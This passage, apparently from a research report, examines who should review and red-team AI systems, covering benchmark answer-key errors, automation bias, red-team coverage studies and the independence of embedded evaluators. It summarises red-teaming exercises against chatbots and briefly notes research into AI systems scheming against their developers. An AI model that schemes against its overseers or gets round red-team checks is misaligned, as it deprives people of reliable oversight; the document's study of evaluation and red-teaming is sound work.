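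The way the organisers selected questions made such errors more common. They wanted questions that were too hard for AI, so they accepted only those that leading models got wrong. But a model also appears to fail when it is right and the answer key is wrong. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys. If the models miss 30% of the 950 sound questions and disagree with 48 of the 50 wrong keys, 285 sound questions and 48 with wrong keys remain. The share of wrong keys has risen from 5% to about 14% before any reviewer sees the questions. A check that seems adequate for the original 1,000 may therefore be too weak for the remaining 333.

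After the audit, Phan and colleagues had experts re-check questions in the disputed subjects. They found a disagreement rate of 18%, which rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count as disagreement. They estimated a rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. These figures don't directly contradict FutureHouse's 29%, because an answer can conflict with a published paper while most experts still accept it. The jump from 18% to 25% shows how much an error rate can depend on the rule for counting votes. The organisers planned to keep revising the questions in a version called HLE-Rolling.

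In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later reviewed all 2,500 questions. They had outside specialists judge each question and its answer, compared the answer with repeated attempts by several AI models, and left the decision to their own experts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For flawed questions that seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and a final reviewer chose between them or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 were uncertain, often because the experts couldn't establish the right answer.

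Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only a question's notation or explanation, not its answer. Of the questions that failed the first check, 37% of those in mathematics and 38% of those in biology and medicine had a wrong answer. In engineering and the humanities, the experts more often recorded that they couldn't tell.

On questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the problem or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. This suggests that many answers marked wrong under the old keys were correct. However, the revisers had seen AI models' answers while they worked, so they may sometimes have accepted those answers too readily. If so, scores would rise even where a correction was mistaken.

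One correction shows how hard it can be to separate error from disagreement. In the technique in question, a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the draft should be accepted if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than always, because computer chips round numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, reasoning that the question was about the algorithm and not the hardware. An engineer who had run such a test might still defend the old answer.

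Generalists would have made these errors too, since in the same five minutes they would have had even less chance of recognising a false claim about chemistry. They do sometimes catch errors that take only general knowledge to spot, as Snow and colleagues' crowd workers did with the president of Egypt. To catch other errors, the developer has to change the procedure. It could have another specialist answer each question without seeing the key, as GPQA's organisers did, and investigate whenever the specialist's answer differs from the key.

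### What experts look at without seeing

More time doesn't always help if reviewers are concentrating on something else. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans of lungs for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set of scans. Twenty radiologists didn't report it, although eye-tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it.

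The experiment also included 25 people with no medical training, and none of them saw the gorilla, so the result doesn't favour reviewers without a specialist's habits. They also found only about 12% of the nodules, compared with the radiologists' 55%. The task seems to have caused people to miss the gorilla, since both groups were looking for small white spots. A gorilla in a lung is harmless and absurd, so the experiment doesn't show how often radiologists overlook an unexpected disease.

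A pharmacist who has to check the dose in every answer might similarly miss that a chatbot has ignored a mention of pregnancy, when lisinopril is dangerous. Giving a generalist the same checklist wouldn't solve the problem, but adding a second reviewer with a different task might help, such as looking for anything in the user's message that the answer doesn't address. A generalist could do this, but a pharmacist would have to judge whether the omission was dangerous.

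AI advice can also steer several experts toward the same wrong conclusion. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as ordinary medical sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

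Physicians given sound recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the recommendations in the flawed set were wrong, so the loss on those cases was probably larger. The trial was small, and the researchers wrote the errors themselves, which may have made the errors easier or harder to notice than a model's own mistakes. But its result agrees with the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which wrong advice often misled radiologists too.

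This kind of error is especially damaging to a panel. If three physicians each have an independent 15% chance of being wrong, their majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If they all read the same bad recommendation and each then has a 50% chance of accepting it, their majority is wrong half the time. The developer would see three qualified people in agreement and might not realise that their agreement came from the same recommendation. Generalists are unlikely to be safer, since the non-radiologists in the X-ray experiment followed wrong advice more often than the radiologists. Withholding the advice from at least some reviewers helps, whatever their training.

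### Judging work close to one's own

Training can also affect how harshly experts judge. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes a medical grant competition in which 142 researchers each scored 15 of 150 research proposals, assigned at random, without knowing who had written them. Researchers tended to give lower scores to proposals closer to their own field. Highly novel proposals also got lower scores.

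Reviewers were assigned at random, so they could not pick proposals they expected to like or dislike. Their closeness to the subject, rather than the quality of the proposals, therefore probably caused the lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues thought that limits in how people evaluate new ideas explained the pattern better than self-interest did, such as a wish to hold back rivals.

The scores alone can't show whether the close experts were wrong, because nobody knew which proposals would have led to good research. These experts may have seen real weaknesses that others missed, as a pharmacist would in a well-written answer that recommends an overdose. Or they may have noticed every small flaw in a familiar method and overlooked similar flaws in an unfamiliar one.

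In either case, a developer could draw the wrong conclusion when it compares subjects. If thyroid specialists grade a chatbot's answers about the thyroid, but general physicians grade its answers about a rare disease, the thyroid answers may score lower even if they are as good or better. The developer might then spend its effort improving the stronger subject. It could detect the problem by having a few reviewers who know both subjects equally well score a sample of answers from each.

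Generalists never learned a profession's shared standards, so they can avoid the errors those standards cause. Rastogi and colleagues found that the raters trained in safety policy in their study were more lenient than the public about images showing stereotypes. A panel of only these raters would have been just as lenient, whatever its size. An outsider may notice that a rule excuses something offensive. But outsiders also share habits, such as the crowd workers' preference for literal translations. When a specialist and a generalist disagree, the developer therefore needs to ask both for their reasons and have someone check any factual claim the disagreement depends on.

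## Red-teaming: who finds which failures

When graders disagree about an answer, the developer has to work out who is right. In red-teaming, it hardly matters if most of the team missed a failure, because one person who can reproduce it is enough. The team's success depends on how many different failures its members find between them. Someone who finds only a few can therefore add more than someone who finds many, if nobody else would have found those few.

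### How finds add up

To predict what a team will find, start with the chance that everyone misses a particular failure. Suppose that member i finds it with probability p_i, and that whether one member finds it has no bearing on whether another does. Then

P(at least one member finds it) = 1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_k).

Adding up this probability over all the failures gives the number of different failures the team should find.

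A hypothetical medical chatbot has 100 failures. Sixty are technical, such as a wrong dose for people with kidney disease, and 40 are everyday, such as a cruel reply to a frightened parent. An expert finds each technical failure with probability 0.4 and each everyday one with probability 0.1. For a member of the public, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.3. Six experts all miss a given technical failure with probability 0.6⁶, or about 5%, so they should find about 57 of the 60.

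| Team | Technical | Everyday | Different failures | Reports, with duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experts | 57 | 19 | 76 | 168 |
| Five experts, one member of the public | 56 | 23 | 79 | 155 |
| Three of each | 49 | 30 | 79 | 129 |
| Six members of the public | 16 | 35 | 51 | 90 |

An expert working alone would find 28 failures, and a member of the public would find 15. Five experts together find about 72. A sixth expert would add only about four new failures, while adding a member of the public instead would add seven. Teams of experts and members of the public also submit fewer duplicate reports for someone to sort through.

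Price can change the comparison, because twenty-five members of the public may cost no more than one highly paid expert. Together they would find about 83 of these failures. They would still miss 17 of the technical ones, and more if there were some that nobody in the pool could find.

The results also depend heavily on reviewers finding failures independently of one another. If all six experts had learned the same tricks and found the same failures, they would find 28 in total instead of 76. A team can do better than the formula predicts if its members agree to search in different places.

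### A phone call to the bank

In a study of software design, Nielsen and Molich (1990), in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, found that individuals who examined a design for usability problems spotted only 20% to 51% of them. Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, compared reviewers with different kinds of expertise. The reviewers read the script of a call to a bank's automated phone system, in which a customer tries to transfer $1,000 and learns only at the end that the service isn't available to them. The script contained 16 known usability problems.

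The novices were computer science students with no training in usability. The specialists had that training, and the "double" specialists also had experience with telephone systems. Nielsen measured group performance by repeatedly drawing random groups and counting a problem as found if any member had found it.

| Evaluators | Number | Average for one person | Average for a group |
|---|---|---|---|
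| Novices | 31 | 22% | 51% with five people |
| Specialists | 19 | 41% | 74% with three, 87% with five |
| Double specialists | 14 | 60% | 81% with two, 90% with three |

If each novice had a 22% chance of finding each problem, five novices together would have found 71% of the problems. They found 51%, because some problems were much harder than others. While 68% of novices noticed that the refusal came too late, at most 6% noticed any one of the eight hardest problems, which made up half the list. Applying the same calculation to each problem separately predicts 49%, close to the actual result. A developer that knows only its red-teamers' average success rate will therefore overestimate how many more problems it would find by adding red-teamers.

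The double specialists' advantage over the other specialists came largely from five problems tied to using a telephone. For example, the menu gave each number before saying what it did, so callers had to remember the number while they listened. Of the double specialists, 71% noticed this, compared with 11% of the other specialists and 3% of the novices. The two groups of specialists did about equally well on many of the remaining problems. Even among the double specialists, only 21% pointed out that the final message didn't tell the customer how to solve the problem.

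More than half of the novices found each of the three most serious problems, so a few untrained people might be enough to catch the worst faults in a design like this one. But these faults were visible in a short script, whereas a red-teamer has to provoke a failure before anyone can see it.

The percentages are also somewhat too high, because the list left out any problem that everyone missed. Nielsen added six of the 16 problems after reading the evaluators' reports. Any red-team exercise on a real chatbot has the same limitation, because nobody knows the full number of failures.

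### Where different teams look

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic asked 324 American crowd workers to make its chatbots behave badly. The workers chose their own topics and made 38,961 attempts, but about 50 people made about 80% of them, so the search was less varied than the size of the crowd suggests. Workers were paid a fixed amount for every five conversations, and some earned more per hour by repeating one request with small changes, which added little to the range of failures found.

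In a sample of the attempts, the most common aims were to provoke discrimination, hate speech and violence. Nobody tried to misuse the models' ability to write code, although their training data included code. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that more domain experts might have filled this gap. Anthropic's staff also tested the models informally and found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the crowd's data. Ganguli and colleagues didn't count what the staff missed, so the comparison doesn't show which group had better coverage.

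*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind exercise that used random assignment to spread the search for failures more evenly. A program generated random instructions for each of 225 red-teamers before every conversation. The instructions specified which safety rule to try to break, how hard to push and what sort of use to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, they also specified a demographic group to target. The red-teamers still chose the topic.

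Weidinger and colleagues then compared samples of their conversations with samples from Anthropic's crowd and from a public contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention, in 2023. They added conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly, and sorted everything into 20 subjects. These are five of them:

| Subject | Anthropic's crowd | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
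| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Personal and financial data | 3% | 13% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1% | 30% |
| Images and software | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 13% |

The three red teams concentrated on different subjects, and all of them almost ignored advice and recommendations, the subject that users flagged most. The participants' backgrounds can't explain all of this. STAR's red-teamers were told to look for bias, and they couldn't upload files, which may account for some of the gap in the last row. The figures also include unsuccessful attempts. Still, a developer that looked only at the red teams' results would have learned little about what bothered its users.

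Recruiting red-teamers from a single profession may further narrow the search for failures. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) interviewed 22 people who work on red-teaming, and none reported working with experts from outside computer science to red-team language models.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) took the opposite approach in late 2024. With Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises AI evaluations, it invited 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies from nine Asian countries to test four models for cultural bias. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the experts first decided what to look for. Indian participants added caste, South Koreans added physical appearance, and Vietnamese participants pointed out that people in Vietnam may look down on the young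 rather than the old. A team starting from an American list of biases could easily have missed these.

Local knowledge also helped people recognise failures. One model wrote a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners and gave each a name associated with a different ethnic group. It matched the names to gambling, drunkenness and drug use, following local stereotypes. Someone from elsewhere might not have noticed that the names were linked to ethnic groups.

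Participants earned one to three points for each failure they found, plus bonuses for finding several kinds of bias and for using approaches that others hadn't. This scoring gave them a reason to keep exploring that Anthropic's fixed payments did not.

A month later, 308 people took part online:

| | Invited experts | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Responses they flagged | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Flags that annotators accepted | 1,335 (60%) | 1,887 (61%) |
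| Accepted flags per person | 25 | 6 |

The experts' higher total per person is weak evidence of greater skill, because they came to Singapore for organised sessions while online participants could log in whenever they liked over 12 days. The similar acceptance rates suggest that the online participants' reports were about as reliable, although the two events covered different sets of countries. IMDA didn't publish how many different failures each group found, so it's impossible to tell whether the online participants found any that the experts missed.

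Organisers have also tried broader and more specialised pools. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a pilot for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology with a qualifying round open to any adult living in the United States. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that Singapore ran a second challenge in 2026, this time on leaks of private data, with more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries.

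### Does a matched background help people find failures?

STAR directly compared attacks on a demographic group by its members with attacks by outsiders. Members carried out about half of them. Weidinger and colleagues expected members to produce more realistic attacks because they would know the relevant stereotypes better. Members got the chatbot to break some rule in 41% of attempts and outsiders in 35%. For the specific rule they had been told to target, the figures were 26% and 29%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

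The two groups had equal success rates, but they may have found different failures. Two people who each succeed in 30% of attempts might find the same failure repeatedly, or might have no failures in common. Weidinger and colleagues didn't count how many different failures each group found, so the test doesn't show whether a team needs both groups.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) studies how people who face stereotypes use that experience to expose harmful AI behaviour, and measures the psychological harms and benefits of taking part. A developer that wants their help has to account for the harms as well as the number of failures they find.

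*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known exercise in medicine. The 80 participants were clinicians, students, engineers and other technical professionals, and each team included at least one physician and one person with a background in computer science or engineering. The teams wrote 376 prompts based on realistic medical work, and the organisers ran them on four versions of ChatGPT. Of the 1,504 responses, 20.1% were inappropriate. About half of those contained false information, a third showed bias, and smaller shares were unsafe or breached privacy.

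Chang and colleagues observed that participants with medical backgrounds contributed clinical scenarios, including ethically difficult ones, while technical participants knew more about how to test a model's limits. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review that includes this study, says that mixed expertise helps teams identify weaknesses more fully. This is plausible and fits the coverage example. But Chang's exercise had no teams of only clinicians or only engineers, so it can't show how much mixing expertise helped.

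The results also went out of date quickly. For 81 of the 376 prompts, GPT-3.5 gave an appropriate response but at least one newer version did not. Developers therefore have to rerun old prompts on each new model, which they can do without calling back the people who wrote them.

Software can now do some of the searching for failures too. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that an automated red-teamer had a higher average success rate than human red-teamers in one test, but that it isn't better than people in every case.

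### Noticing a failure and judging it

A red-teamer can provoke a dangerous answer without realising it. A member of the public might get a chatbot to recommend ten times the proper dose of lisinopril and see nothing wrong. In Singapore, annotators checked only the responses that participants had flagged, so a failure like this would have gone unrecorded. In STAR and in Chang's study, other people also read the responses that the red-teamers hadn't reported. This makes missed failures less likely but takes much longer. STAR's participants spent 1,622 hours judging conversations and 1,614 hours red-teaming.

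Checking responses may require different knowledge from provoking them. In one of Chang's examples, ChatGPT gave November 30 as the due date for a patient whose last period began on September 1, a mistake most adults would notice. In another, it ruled out a particular kind of heart attack in a woman with chest pain because her heart tracing didn't show the usual sign. A reviewer with medical training pointed out that the sign can take hours to appear. Other mistakes, such as references to real papers unrelated to the advice they were supposed to support, mainly took patience to find.

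Six medical students with access to a medical library did this checking. Two judged each response, and a third decided when they disagreed. This made the standard more consistent, since the participants had different ideas of what was appropriate. But medical students are not specialists in every field the prompts covered, and Chang and colleagues regretted having no clinical ethicists to help with the review.

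Ganguli and colleagues faced a similar problem with requests for help with weapons or illegal drugs. A crowd worker without a background in chemistry can't tell whether the chatbot's answer would be dangerous or useless. Apparent leaks of personal data were also hard to judge, because the chatbot had invented some of the addresses it gave.

Even without such technical questions, people often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Three reviewers read 1,000 of the Anthropic conversations and rated each attack's success from 0 to 4. Agreement between their ratings and the attacker's own was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. It rose to 0.55 when the researchers left out the attacker's ratings and reduced the others to yes or no. Attackers may see their own work differently, so a developer shouldn't rely on them to decide whether they succeeded.

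In STAR, belonging to the targeted group had a clearer effect on judging failures than on finding them. Members of the group said the chatbot had broken a rule in 45% of conversations, and outsiders in about 39%. The difference was significant for hate speech but not for stereotypes. This adds to earlier evidence that safety ratings vary between social groups. The raters' written reasons partly explain the difference. Members more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudice, and were more willing to excuse an answer with a disclaimer.

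STAR also had a procedure for disagreements. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their reasons. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third person, the arbitrator, read the conversation and both explanations, then added another rating. The developer kept all three ratings. Most arbitrators accepted part of each side's argument. Their ratings aren't independent of the first two, but their explanations can show whether the disagreement comes from the rule. For example, raters disagreed about whether a story that contains a stereotype also promotes it, a question the developer can settle in the instructions.

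IMDA called annotation the hardest part of the Singapore challenge. Annotators had to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful", and some would have preferred a scale for borderline cases. For instance, a model that says one profession earns more than another may be repeating a prejudice or stating a fact. In the in-person event, annotators accepted 67% of the flags in regional languages and 49% of those in English. IMDA suggests that the models may have weaker safeguards in the regional languages. Part of the gap could also come from differences in strictness, because staff connected to IMDA judged the English responses, while an annotator from each country judged those in the regional language.

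Once something is judged a failure, someone must still decide how serious it is. Nielsen decided by himself which problems in the bank call were major and which were minor, but for another system he used the average rating of 11 judges. For a chatbot, a pharmacist could estimate what a wrong dose would do to a patient, and people from the group that an insult targets could say how much it would hurt. They could do this without having found the failure themselves. They may not know how often it will occur in ordinary use, but the developer may be able to estimate that from its records of real conversations.

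These judgements of severity affect who should be on the team. In the invented example, three experts and three members of the public find 79 failures, while six experts find 76. If each technical failure counts for two points and each everyday one for one, the six experts score higher, with 133 points to 128. Five experts and one member of the public score higher still, with 135.

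## Who pays the reviewers, and whether their judgement stays independent

A reviewer may benefit from calling a failure minor. For example, a pharmacist who relies on a developer for work has a reason to judge its chatbot leniently. *Capture* means that a reviewer's judgement shifts towards the interests of the reviewed party or of the reviewer's own profession. It doesn't require dishonesty, because a reviewer who wants to keep a client can settle every borderline case in the client's favour and believe that each decision was right.

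### How judgement can shift

Even pay that doesn't depend on the verdict can distort a review. If a developer pays too little to cover careful checking, a pharmacist can avoid losing money by approving answers at a glance instead of looking up every drug interaction.

Contract renewals can make a panel more lenient even if no reviewer's judgement changes. Suppose a developer starts with ten strict pharmacists and ten lenient ones, and after each project renews the contracts of 90% of the lenient ones but only 60% of the strict ones. After three projects, about seven lenient pharmacists and two strict ones remain. The manager may have dropped strict reviewers only because they seemed slow and argumentative, without noticing that they were strict.

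Developers also control access and publication. An evaluator can't report faults in a model it can't access, and an evaluator that embarrasses a company may not be invited back. This applies equally to unpaid evaluators.

Reviewers' professional self-interest can shift their judgement even without pressure from the developer. Lawyers who write a rubric might award points whenever an answer tells the user to consult a lawyer, which may be good advice but also brings lawyers work. A shared outlook can have a similar effect, because reviewers who trained together and have the same beliefs about AI may find the same weak argument convincing.

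If capture affects the whole pool, it adds to b, the shared bias in the averaging formula. Hiring more reviewers from that pool won't reduce that bias.

### Small pools and large vendors

Specialists are more exposed to pressure from the developer because there are fewer of them. If 20 pharmacists share 1,000 answers, each reviews 50, which is usually enough for the developer to tell someone who approves 90% of answers from someone who approves 70%. If 1,000 generalists review one answer each, the developer learns almost nothing about any of them. Specialists in testing advanced AI also have few possible clients, so a quarrel with one company can take away a large part of their possible work. They have some leverage, though, because a developer that drops a well-known evaluator may struggle to replace them, and other people will ask why they were dropped.

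Generalists depend on the vendor that employs them. In the survey by the Communications Workers of America and TechEquity, 86% of data workers worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents said they were paid for time without tasks. Among those with a set time per task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. The survey didn't measure whether anyone changed a rating to keep their job. But a vendor that wants to please a client can change how a thousand people rate at once by rewriting the guidelines or shortening the time limit, and choosing among those raters by lottery wouldn't prevent this.

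### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on capture comes from a field experiment on pollution audits. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to have outside auditors measure their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when factories no longer choose and pay their auditors.

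The auditors were matched experts, working in four-person teams that had to have degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology. The regulator recertified the teams every two years. No firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably reported measurements they had never taken.

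The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the state regulator changed four things:

- A lottery assigned each factory an auditor from among the certified firms that had volunteered.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
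- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old system, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen. These are the estimated shares of readings within the legal limits:

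| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat readings | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, many false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. The new system reduced the auditors' share to 39%, but only 14% of the repeat readings were in that range, so some auditors were evidently still adjusting their numbers.

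About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and still found higher pollution readings under the new one. The same firms reported differently depending on who hired them and how they were paid, so the lottery can't have worked simply by finding better auditors.

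The experiment can't show how much the lottery contributed, because every factory in the new system got all the changes at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat readings, a factory could bribe whichever auditor the lottery sent. Auditors would still gain business from a reputation for leniency if there were no lottery. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work, a randomly chosen auditor would still have a reason to skip it. They also found non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. The Gujarat experiment therefore gives an AI developer no evidence that a lottery alone would work.

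About 30% of the factories filed no audit report in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison. When the researchers adjusted for this, the fall in false reports was 19 percentage points instead of 23, which is still large.

The Gujarat lottery drew only from certified auditors, so the experiment supports random assignment among experts but doesn't show whether generalists could do the job. It also suggests that a modest number of repeat checks can strongly deter false readings. If each false reading has an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, someone who falsifies ten has only about an 11% chance of avoiding every recheck.

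Repeat checks are harder to interpret when nobody can measure the right answer. An auditor of people who review AI answers would have to mix in some answers with known faults, or look for a pattern across many disagreements. If the paid reviewer is consistently more lenient, that suggests capture, since honest differences should fall in both directions.

Credit ratings offer weaker evidence of a similar effect. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. This was not a randomized experiment, so other differences between the companies could explain the result.

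### Grant reviewers with a stake in the subject

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that excluding anyone with a personal connection to the work, which is one response to capture, can make decisions worse. Li studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where panels of scientists judge applications for medical research grants. Some panel members work in the same area as an applicant and have cited the applicant's research.

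Better information helps reviewers support good projects over weak ones, so funding decisions match the projects' later success more closely, while bias leads reviewers to favour projects in a familiar area whether they are good or not. Li found both better information and bias among reviewers judging work in their own area. The American Economic Association's *Do experts really know better?* charts funding decisions against the citations that projects later received, which reviewers couldn't have known. The relationship was stronger when reviewers worked in closely related fields.

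Suppose a funder receives 100 good applications and 100 weak ones. An impartial outsider approves 60 of the good ones and 40 of the weak ones, so 60% of the approved projects are good. A scientist from the same field as the applicants approves 90 good ones and, partly out of loyalty to the field, 50 weak ones, so 64% are good. If loyalty led the scientist to approve 70 weak ones, the share would fall to 56% and the outsider would be the better judge. Even at 64%, the scientist approves 40 more projects than the outsider, and with a fixed budget the money for them has to come from other fields.

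Li concluded that the benefits of expertise at the NIH slightly outweighed the harm from bias, so seeking impartial reviewers might lower the quality of decisions. But citations are an imperfect measure of quality, because the scientists who later cite a project may share the reviewers' tastes. Some of what looks like better information could then be a shared outlook.

Bias can also do harm that doesn't show up in the funded projects. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li points out that researchers who expect unfair treatment may put less effort into their work and applications. The American Economic Association adds that a field that looks "very clubby" may put off students from minorities or rural institutions before they apply.

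In the medical grant competition that Boudreau and colleagues studied, reviewers instead gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field. Those reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals, whereas NIH panels know who is applying, which may explain some of the difference. A developer therefore can't assume that experts close to a subject are lenient and simply adjust for it by lowering the scores they give.

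### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Most of the evidence about AI reviewers documents conflicts of interest without measuring whether they change reviewers' verdicts. Capture is a risk in AI oversight, but nobody has measured it there the way the Gujarat experiment did.

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians and released in November 2024. OpenAI paid for it, but the contract barred Epoch from disclosing this until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. OpenAI reported that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a record. Epoch explained the arrangement in January 2025, after public criticism. Some of the mathematicians had written problems without knowing about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, apart from a set that Epoch held back for checking. Epoch said that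 OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to be open about the arrangement.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems or that Epoch favoured it. Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 and published a score of only about 10%. OpenAI's earlier test had used a different version and probably more computing power, so the gap isn't evidence of cheating either. The harm came from secrecy, which for several weeks kept mathematicians and readers from taking the funding into account.

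### People who may be training their replacements

Many professionals who grade AI work have a personal stake in how good it becomes. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each, to help make their own jobs obsolete. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 52% of data workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own.

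It's hard to predict how this would affect reviewers' judgement. A financial analyst who fears for her job might want to mark an AI's memo harshly, but if her criticisms are accurate, they will help the developer improve the model. To hold the model back, she would have to give wrong ratings, and she could lose the contract if the vendor compared her ratings with other reviewers'. She might just as easily become more lenient to keep the work coming.

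Professionals sometimes rate AI work lower when they know its source, as Shekar's physicians and Harasta's lawyers did. Self-interest could explain this, but so could distrust of a new technology.

### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

By late 2026, outside specialists were working inside two of the leading AI companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company said it can't publish everything that bears on safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and report their conclusions. It wants evaluators who know how tests of advanced models can go wrong, hold no equity in the company, and don't depend on it financially or operationally.

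Anthropic chose METR. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six members of the METR team work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto publication. METR has previously evaluated models without payment from their developers, although it accepted free access and computing credits.

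Anthropic has a more conventional arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays to embed evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said a shared fund or government money would be better. Either would be close to what the regulator and researchers set up in Gujarat. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but having other clients didn't make the Gujarat auditors honest.

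In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

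Evaluators' beliefs raise similar concerns. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long treated AI as a serious danger. An evaluator who shares that view of AI might be too ready to see a threat, just as one with friends on a company's staff might be too trusting. Such ties don't show that a particular report is wrong, and Li's findings suggest that excluding everyone who has them could also remove the people best able to find a hidden problem.

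METR has contradicted Anthropic in public at least once. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a report in which Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This is some evidence that access hasn't silenced METR. But readers couldn't see most of the evidence behind METR's conclusion, so they had to trust its judgement much as they would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic's.

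### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" there too. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that investigates how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside them.

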